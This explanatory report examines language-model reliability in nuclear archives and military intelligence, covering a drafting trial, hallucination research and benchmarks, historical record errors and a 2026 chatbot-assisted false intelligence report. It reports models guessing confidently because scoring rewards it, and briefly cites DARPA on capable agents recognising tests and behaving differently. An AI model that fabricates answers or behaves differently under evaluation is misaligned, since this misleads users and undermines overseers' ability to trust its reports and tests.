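The researchers varied five settings one at a time. The normal passage length was 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 300 tokens, the draft described the reactor building at length but neglected the other structures. At 600, it had the most technical detail, and at 2,400, it repeated the reactor building section almost word for word. Neighbouring passages normally overlapped by 180 tokens so that a sentence near a cut would keep its context. Without overlap, the draft did not reliably reach the later structures, and with twice the normal overlap, it began to repeat itself.

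Another setting was the minimum relevance score a passage needed before the model could use it. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the draft included secondary control centres and other features that many nuclear sites have but that the source documents did not clearly support. With a threshold of 100 per cent, the draft left out the building's wind and snow loads. Allowing more passages from each document added detail about the cooling system but also left unfilled placeholders such as "[Facility Name]".

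Sinha Roy and colleagues describe these as trade-offs, which seems right, but the evidence is weak. They judged the drafts by reading them and repeated the runs for only one of the five settings, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, a software administrator who adjusts a relevance threshold could unknowingly remove a snow load from a safety document.

### Half the work, by estimate

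The safety analysts found many faults in the full chapter. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum DOME can host. It also contained leftover instructions, first-person comments and fragments of conversation between the agents. An editor can spot and delete these immediately, but the figure of 10,500 was more dangerous because it looked like every other number in the text.

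Some of the faults came from the inputs. The software that prepared the documents for searching could not process tables or images, which contained many of the parameters. Some values did not exist because the reactor was hypothetical. The people who wrote the prompts were not nuclear safety specialists.

Even so, the analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about 50 per cent of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. It gave them an outline and a good deal of descriptive text. Nobody timed the work, but later in the same report the estimate is described as a "demonstrated" reduction.

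Checking a language model's draft can use up the time the model saved. Suppose a chapter contains 300 figures and takes 100 hours to write by hand, or 50 with a model. Tracing every figure to its source at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which is all the time saved. A chapter written by hand needs checking too, but its author had the source open when copying each figure.

### Why models guess

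*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why a model invents an answer when it could decline. Poor retrieval doesn't explain this behaviour. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

The first part concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn. Others, such as birthdays, are arbitrary. A person's name does not predict their birthday, so a model trained on too little text about the person can only spread its probability over many dates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked such errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

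The later paper generalises this by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can be turned into a recogniser by labelling a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement. The misclassification rate is how often the recogniser is wrong on an even mix of true and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching reality. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is usually small after the initial training. If the recogniser does no better than chance, its misclassification rate is one half, and the model will be wrong almost every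 time it names a date.

The expiry date of a warhead component is arbitrary in much the same way, at least to a model that has never seen the schedule. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the schedule, but when retrieval fails, the model is again predicting an arbitrary fact. The proof covers systems with or without search.

None of this means a finished product has to make up facts. The researchers point out that a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second part of their explanation covers why later training doesn't make models say "I don't know" more often.

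Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. In the hypothetical case of weapon 4471, the most likely expiry month, March, had a probability of 40 per cent. Answering "March" would earn 0.4 points on average, and declining to answer would earn none. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore favour guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit.

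Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering "March" would then score 0.4 − 0.6 × 9, or −5 on average, so declining would be better.

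The arithmetic is sound, and the account fits the invented meaning of MSLB quite well. But the account rests on an analysis of incentives rather than an experiment that trained the same model under both scoring rules. It also does little to explain the 55 psig figure, which the model repeated from its input.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident.

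A system can be well calibrated and still not be very helpful. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions about expiry dates and get 80 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 80 per cent. System B gives 98 per cent to 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62 per cent to the other 50, of which 31 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a clerk has time to check only half the answers, with system A the clerk must pick at random and will find about 10 of the 20 errors. With system B the clerk can check the 50 doubtful answers and find 19.

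Later training can damage this signal. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and Vempala describe a trade-off in which developers accept worse calibration to get fewer fabrications. This trade-off often makes sense for a consumer product, but less clearly for an archive, because the remaining errors become harder to find.

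### How far newer models have improved

In February 2025, Mapes and colleagues in Idaho asked OpenAI's best available models for six containment design pressures at five sites. The reasoning models o1-pro and o3-mini-high each got two right. With "deep research", which spends about eight minutes searching and reasoning over documents, o1-pro got four right and o3-mini-high got all six. However, when they added "in psig" to the question about one plant, o3-mini-high with deep research gave wrong answers.

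Those models are now old. More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. A model that always guesses would score 100 per cent, even if it were wrong on only one question in a thousand.

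Some models have improved greatly on this measure. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In early December 2026, two of its successors, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

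Other developers' models have changed differently. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent of the older question set correctly, against 65.4 per cent for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate was higher, at 72.6 per cent against 63.6. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions missed gives about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions for Fable 5 and 24 for Fable 5.1, so the newer model gave slightly more wrong answers even though it also gave more correct ones.

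Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the board, with 79 per cent of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so it answered about 12 questions in every hundred wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, so it can't have given more than about 4 wrong answers per hundred questions. A weapons archive might sensibly prefer Gemini, which declines more often, even though it ranks lower. But a low rate is not enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third on this measure with 8 per cent.

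The wide spread suggests that developers can train models to abstain if they choose to, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Scoring has also begun to change. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, and a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

These results measure abstention more than calibration, since the scores don't depend on stated probabilities. They also test what models can recall, while a nuclear records system mostly answers from retrieved documents. A model that abstains well should be less likely to invent a meaning for MSLB, and it might also respond to the brackets around 55. But if the search returned last year's expiry schedule with nothing to mark it as old, the model would have no cue to abstain.

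Nuclear users may also have to wait for the improvements. When Idaho ran its drafting trial in February 2026, GPT-4o was almost two years old, and the government cloud service that hosted the tool had not yet approved anything newer than the GPT-4 series. The planned replacement was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already superseded.

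## How a wrong record becomes a wrong action

The Idaho researchers were testing a tool, so nobody acted on the wrong containment pressure. In live work, a wrong entry reaches people who did not write it, have a job to do and usually have good reason to trust it. Three American cases from before chatbots show how far such an entry can spread. In a fourth, in spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot's help.

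### A test attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command centre in Colorado showed many Soviet missiles flying towards the United States. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon, at its reserve command centre and at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers called a conference of senior commanders to assess the threat. Fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the aircraft meant to carry the President in a nuclear war took off without him on board.

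NORAD's staff also contacted the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a missile. After about six minutes the officers were satisfied that no attack was under way. They were experienced at making this judgment, because in the 18 months to June 1980 the warning system produced roughly 150 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack had begun.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on the false alerts to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980, and the General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit agency was then called, issued its own report in 1981. A test scenario that had got into the live warning computers caused the alerts. NORAD later built a separate centre for testing its software.

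The scenario's writers meant it to resemble a real attack, and nothing on the screens marked it as a test. The four command centres saw matching data because all of it came from NORAD's computers, so their agreement did not confirm an attack. The radar and satellite stations were an independent source because their readings had not passed through the computers that held the test data.

A fault in June 1980 was easier to recognise. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted like attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip began replacing some zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles and then many more, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers soon suspected the computers because the numbers were inconsistent. The 1979 scenario was more convincing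 because it was coherent, and a language model's errors are usually coherent too.

### Missile parts in place of batteries

In 2006 Taiwan ordered helicopter batteries from the United States and received four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles. The assemblies contain electrical fuzes, which trigger the warhead as it nears its target. They hold no nuclear material, but their design is classified.

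Pentagon officials described the sequence at a briefing in March 2008. An Air Force base in Wyoming had sent the assemblies to a Defense Logistics Agency warehouse in Utah in March 2005. Around August 2006, the warehouse shipped them to Taiwan as batteries. Taiwan reported that it had not received what it ordered, and US officials thought it had been sent the wrong batteries. They realised what the containers held only in March 2008, about 19 months after the shipment.

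Taiwan's complaint was good evidence that something had gone wrong. But the paperwork listed batteries, so the officials who read the complaint looked for a mistake about batteries. A false record can go uncorrected despite contrary evidence because people use the record to interpret that evidence.

The Pentagon's rules also called for an inventory every three months. About six should have taken place while the assemblies were in Taiwan, and the officials at the briefing could not yet explain why none had revealed the loss. An inventory can fail if staff count containers without opening them, or if they only compare one list with another.

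Robert Gates, the defence secretary, asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate. Gates forced out the Air Force's two top leaders over the findings, which he summarised publicly in June 2008. Standards in the Air Force's nuclear work had been slipping for years, and its own inspections had not caught the decline.

### Six live warheads on a routine flight

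On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring this type of missile, and all 12 should have carried dummy warheads. The missiles hung in two racks of six, one for each wing of a B-52 bomber. The airmen fetched one wrong rack, and its six missiles carried nuclear warheads.

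The Air Force presented its findings that October, and a Defense Science Board task force led by retired general Larry Welch published a review in February 2008. Planners had changed which missiles to send, but the change did not reach the crew that fetched them. Minot stored missiles with live and dummy warheads in the same bunker. They look much the same from outside, so an airman has to check through a small window in the missile's body to tell them apart.

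Several people could still have caught the mistake:

- The crew in the bunker did not inspect every missile.
- The crew that towed the racks away did not verify what they held.
- The base's munitions control centre did not look up the serial numbers in its database, which would have revealed the live warheads.
- The crew that attached the racks to the bomber did not notice the warheads either.
- The bomber's radar navigator inspected the missiles under only one wing, where the warheads were dummies.

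The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next morning. It stood there for about nine hours before a crew arriving to unload the missiles noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that six nuclear weapons were missing from the bunker.

On paper, this transfer was well protected. Suppose that each of five checks misses a live warhead one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all five checks will miss it only once in 100,000 transfers (0.1⁵). But each crew at Minot could assume that an earlier crew had looked, and investigators found that airmen had replaced the official scheduling process with an informal one. This was a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate checks fail for one shared reason. In the worst case, five such checks catch no more than one check would, and a live warhead gets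 through one time in ten.

The database at Minot was right about the warheads all along. A good record did not help because everyone worked from a different one.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The fourth case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

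An analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI twice to produce the report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's story. The analyst first gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. The familiar format apparently made the report look like conventional intelligence, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

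Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the relevant passage of CNN's story, which relied on four anonymous sources. All four described plans to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it and found the chatbot's mistake.

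One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgement. A boarding would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but China could have responded in many ways short of fighting.

Within days, retellings of CNN's story had lost some of its sourcing. Ynet credits all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot as having made up its conclusion, whereas the passage on Slashdot says only that it "inaccurately identified the material". These slips are small, but someone who read only the retellings would think the evidence stronger than it is.

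CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the two kinds are not necessarily very different, so knowing which one was used might not explain much. CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

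It is also unclear how the chatbot went wrong. It could have misread a term in the manifest, retrieved an intercept about a different ship or fabricated the link to nuclear weapons. Each error would need a different remedy.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN also did not report how the error was discovered. A check worked, though very late, if a rule required officials to examine the underlying intelligence before any boarding, but the military was lucky if one officer happened to have a doubt.

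The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP. China's state-run Global Times published a reaction from academics. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) reports that Shen Yi of Fudan University warned about the risks of putting speed before verification.

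The most substantial official reaction came from three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether other significant failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. Their letter cites press reports, so it strengthens the case for an inquiry but adds no new evidence about the ship.

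### What Directive 203 requires

In the same letter, the senators wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". The United States already has tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive grew out of a 2004 law that Congress passed after the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons.

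One of the Iraq failures closely resembles the case of the Chinese ship, in that analysts mistook ordinary goods for nuclear components. In 2002 the CIA and most other US agencies judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the available information had pointed to rockets. It also found that the public version of the 2002 assessment had dropped phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts. AI played no part in either error.

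Three of the directive's nine standards of analytic tradecraft apply directly to the ship report. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, and distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements.

To express how likely something is, analysts choose from a fixed scale:

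| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that a claim is true, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. An analyst with one partial manifest might think it likely that a ship carries centrifuge parts, but have low confidence in that estimate. The directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

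Stating a likelihood is especially important when the thing an analyst is looking for is rare. Suppose that 1,000 ships carry equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and only one of them is supplying a weapons programme. A chatbot flags that ship with a probability of 99 per cent and each of the others with a probability of 2 per cent. It will flag about 20 innocent ships, so the chance that a flagged ship is the real supplier is

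0.99 / (0.99 + 999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.047

or just under 5 per cent. The right term on the directive's scale would be "almost no chance". The chatbot in this hypothetical case is wrong about only 2 per cent of ships, and its finding would justify further inquiry but not a boarding party.

It is unclear whether the directive applied to the ship report, because it governs analytic products from the intelligence agencies, and a military command also circulates other kinds of report. If it did apply, its duty to describe methods is broad enough to cover a chatbot, although the directive predates such tools. An analyst who followed the three standards would have separated what the manifest listed from what the intercepts contained, and said that a chatbot had connected the two.

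### How the four errors lasted, and how they ended

| Case | Lost provenance | Missing doubt | Who relied on the error | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Nothing identified the data as a test | The screens showed an attack as fact | Four command centres and the fighter crews | About 6 minutes |
| Taiwan, 2006 | The paperwork did not match the contents | Officials questioned only the type of battery | The warehouse, the shippers and the officials who read the complaint | About 19 months |
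| Minot, 2007 | A change of plan did not reach the crew | A skipped check looked like a completed one | Each later crew, and the bomber's crew | About 36 hours |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Readers apparently could not see the chatbot's part | Unknown, but the report looked routine | Commanders, aircrews and a boarding party | Unknown |

Errors can last longer where people have more time to check. The officers at NORAD had less than half an hour before missiles could land, and they found their error in six minutes. They expected false alarms and had a rehearsed procedure and an independent source to consult. The error at the Utah warehouse lasted more than a year and a half, because workers there had no deadline and no particular reason to open a box marked as batteries.

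Time pressure still does harm, and an operation can itself create time pressure. Once aircraft are in the air and a ship is moving, every minute spent checking makes the interception harder. Officials are more likely to have time for a second check before they launch anything.

People discovered the errors when they looked beyond the records. NORAD's staff called the stations, the crew at Barksdale looked at the missiles, and officials eventually learned what was in Taiwan's containers. In the Chinese case, officials examined what was behind the report. Proofreading probably would not have revealed the error, because the AI had formatted the report correctly.

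In late February 2026, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account in which investigators found two central failures. People had missed an analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's systems did not share data. As at Minot, the right information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

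Keating reports that the military struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI command-and-control system. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many people work in parallel. It is still unclear how much Maven contributed to the error. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

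### What AI added

Much of what went wrong with the ship report was human error. The analyst passed on a conclusion without confirming it, and commanders began an operation before anyone had examined its basis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or pass on their doubts. With AI, Schneider said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

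There were institutional failings too. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China. Some bureaucratic barriers waste time, but others are safety checks, such as a rule that a second analyst must confirm a cargo before a report goes out.

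The chatbot made these failings worse in at least three ways. First, it added a step to the analysis that no person had reasoned through. In 2002, the Energy Department's experts could argue with the CIA's analysts about the tubes because both sides had reasons they could defend. If a commander had asked what showed that the ship's cargo was nuclear, the analyst could only have repeated the chatbot's explanation or redone the analysis.

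The chatbot also blended open sources with signals intelligence. Officers tend to give secret intercepts more weight than something from a website. When a conclusion combines the two, a reader can't tell how much of it rests on each and may assume the intercepts support all of it.

The formatting probably did the most damage. A wrong answer in a chat window misleads one analyst. To turn it into an official report, the analyst once had to write out the sources and reasoning, and might have noticed that the reasoning was missing. AI can now produce the format without that work, so the format, like fluent wording, is no longer evidence that a person has thought the matter through.

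The senators demand reports with no AI-generated errors, which no staff could guarantee, with or without AI. Disclosure is more achievable, and the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, as Schuler describes them, already require military systems to be traceable. A line at the top of the ship report disclosing that a chatbot had identified the cargo and no analyst had confirmed it could have been enough to make a commander pause.

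## How much reliability is needed, and whether testing can show it

Nobody can promise records without errors, so an organisation that uses a language model on them has to decide how many errors it can tolerate. That depends mostly on what happens to an error after the model makes it.

### Expected harm

expected harm = uses × error rate × chance of escape × consequence

A use is one occasion when someone relies on the output. The chance of escape is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and the consequence is the average harm from an error that escapes.

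Suppose a model summarises two million records, roughly the number that Terrier searches at Los Alamos, and somebody relies on each summary once. If 0.1 per cent of the summaries are wrong, that makes 2,000 errors. If readers catch nine in ten, 200 go unnoticed.

In an office, 200 errors that readers miss would cost $20,000 if each wasted an hour of somebody's time at $100 an hour. In a weapons archive, suppose that one in a hundred missed errors leads a team to repeat experiments costing $2.5 million, the cost of those that the Rocky Flats records made unnecessary. The expected cost of 200 missed errors is then $5 million, or 250 times as much, even though the model makes errors and readers miss them at the same rates as in the office.

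Rare disasters can matter even more. If one escaped error in 100,000 contributed to a $10 billion accident, that would add $20 million to the expected harm. But the chance of such an accident would be only about 0.2 per cent, so the laboratory would almost certainly see none and could easily conclude that the tool was safe.

The number of summaries with errors also depends on whether the 0.1 per cent applies to whole summaries or single statements. If it applies to statements and each summary contains 20, about 2 per cent of the summaries will contain an error, or 40,000 instead of 2,000.

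### Safety goals for weapons and reactors

According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, US agencies in the 1960s quoted probabilities of an accidental nuclear detonation without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Some agencies gave the probability of a detonation if an accident happened, while others also factored in the chance of the accident. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits that made these conditions explicit. Weapon designers still follow essentially the same limits, called the Walske criteria.

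The NRC's 1986 policy statement sets safety goals for reactors. For people who live near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying from all other accidents, and a similar goal covers cancer. Because these risks are hard to calculate, NRC staff usually work with two accident frequencies instead.

| Goal | Limit | What it measures |
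|---|---|---|
| Walske, normal conditions | 1 in a billion | Accidental nuclear detonation, per warhead, over its lifetime |
| Walske, abnormal conditions | 1 in a million | Accidental nuclear detonation, per warhead, once an accident such as a crash or fire has happened |
| One-point safety | 1 in a million | Nuclear detonation if the warhead's conventional explosive goes off at a single point |
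| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Severe damage to the fuel, per reactor, per year |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | A release of radioactive material that could kill people nearby before they can leave, per reactor, per year |

The first two limits apply before the warhead receives its pre-arm signal, which comes with a launch. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) defines a nuclear detonation as a yield above four pounds of TNT. The limits don't cover the scattering of plutonium. In a 1966 crash at Palomares, Spain, the conventional explosives in two bombs went off and contaminated the ground but produced no nuclear yield. A similar crash today would therefore not count as a nuclear detonation under the criteria.

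The reactor figures are goals rather than licence conditions. The United States has about 94 power reactors, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the country would average about one such accident a century.

### What carries over to documents

None of these numbers is an error rate for sentences. A wrong sentence causes an accident only if other things fail too, so a document tool does not need a one-in-a-million error rate just because a warhead has a one-in-a-million limit.

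A facility could instead work backwards from an accident goal. Suppose it will accept one serious accident in 100,000 years from errors in its document tool. Staff ask the tool 1,000 safety questions a year and miss one wrong answer in ten. If one missed error in 10,000 causes an accident, the highest acceptable error rate is

10⁻⁵ / (1,000 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻³

or 0.1 per cent. If one missed error in 100 causes an accident, the acceptable rate falls to one in 100,000. A facility would struggle to find out which of these is closer to the truth, because serious accidents are so rare.

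The weapon designers had the same problem. Weaver explains that too few weapons had been in accidents to calculate the odds from experience. Engineers at Sandia therefore studied how the parts behaved in fires and crashes, and found that circuit boards could melt and short-circuit and that an impact could force switches closed. They then designed the weapon to fail safely. For example, a part essential for detonation contains a material that melts well before the protective barriers around it give way.

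They also combined independent safety systems. If two systems each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together one time in a million. Wolfgang notes that to verify a single system to that level, the laboratories would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than they would ever build.

A records office could copy some of this. Its software could refuse to issue a replacement schedule when a date has no source, and two people could check the date against separate documents. But the evidence would be weaker, because weapon engineers can measure the temperature at which a material melts, while no comparable measurement establishes when a language model will write a wrong date. Multiplying the failure probabilities also works only if the checks are independent, and the five checks at Minot were not.

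### The rule of three

Suppose a tester asks a tool n questions and every answer is right. If the tool has a chance p of getting each question wrong, and the questions are independent, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still give a perfect run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

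p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong records in two million, at that bound | Time to mark the answers, at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 500 hours |
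| 3 million | 0.0001% | 2 | 500,000 hours |

One expert could mark 3,000 answers in about three months, which is feasible for a weapons laboratory. Marking 3 million would take about 250 years of full-time work, and the test would need more questions than the archive has documents.

Even the small test reliably exposes a bad tool, since one that gets 5 per cent of questions wrong has only about two chances in ten million of answering all 300 correctly. But even a good tool is likely to make a mistake in a long test. With a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, it has only a 5 per cent chance of answering 3,000 questions without error, and it would need a rate of about 0.023 per cent to have an even chance. A single wrong answer raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4,700 questions to support a claim of 0.1 per cent.

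The questions also have to be independent. If a tester draws 3,000 questions from 30 documents, and the tool tends to get either everything right or everything wrong about each document, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound is nearer 10 per cent.

### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

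Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, its total running time on test grew almost twelvefold, but its estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

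They also worked out what a perfect run is worth to someone who knows nothing else about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, after testing for only 1,000, must have had good reason to expect a million before the test began.

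Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. They cite draft British guidance from 1991, under which nuclear safety assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate equipment.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the billion-to-one standard in about 16 months. A language model in an archive is more like this than like a flight computer, because it could answer thousands of test questions overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to establish whether each answer is right. For a question about an old weapons test, that can mean an expert reading the original report.

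A laboratory can test whether a tool meets a target error rate of 0.1 per cent, and with effort perhaps 0.01 per cent, but it can't show a rate of one in a million by asking the tool questions.

### New questions and new models

A test result applies to later work only if the test questions are a fair sample of that work. Staff who write test questions will probably choose clear ones about documents they know, while researchers will ask about badly scanned documents and use forgotten abbreviations. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warns that there is no reason to expect the same answers "even for simple rewordings of the same question". In the Idaho test of containment pressure, for example, three wordings produced three different results.

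In older engineering, if a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, so success on a hard input doesn't guarantee success on one that looks easier.

Changing the model makes reliability harder to show. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even after a single repair to ordinary software, the only way to be confident that the repair introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time. A new language model is a much bigger change, because nearly all its internal numbers may be different. A better average score gives some reassurance, but the new model may fail on questions that the old one got right. A new retrieval setting or a new batch of documents can also change the answers.

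Suppose a laboratory replaces its model every six months and passes the 3,000-question test each time. After five years it will have spent 5,000 hours marking answers, but it will still be able to support only the 0.1 per cent claim about its current model, unless it can show that successive models fail in similar ways. If it kept one model for all five years, the evidence would accumulate, but staff would be using an increasingly outdated model.

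DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for universities, proposes directly comparing the behaviour of successive versions. It also says that results from static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance". One reason is that capable AI agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### People make mistakes too

A tool that is wrong once in a thousand times may still be more reliable than the person it replaces. The NRC has published estimates of human error since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann completed the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They put the chance of misreading a digital display at about 1 in 1,000, an analogue meter at 3 in 1,000 and a graph at 1 in 100. Someone who copies a number of more than three digits gets each digit wrong about 1 time in 1,000. Someone who follows a long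 written procedure skips a given step about 3 times in 1,000 if they tick off the steps, and about 1 time in 100 if they don't.

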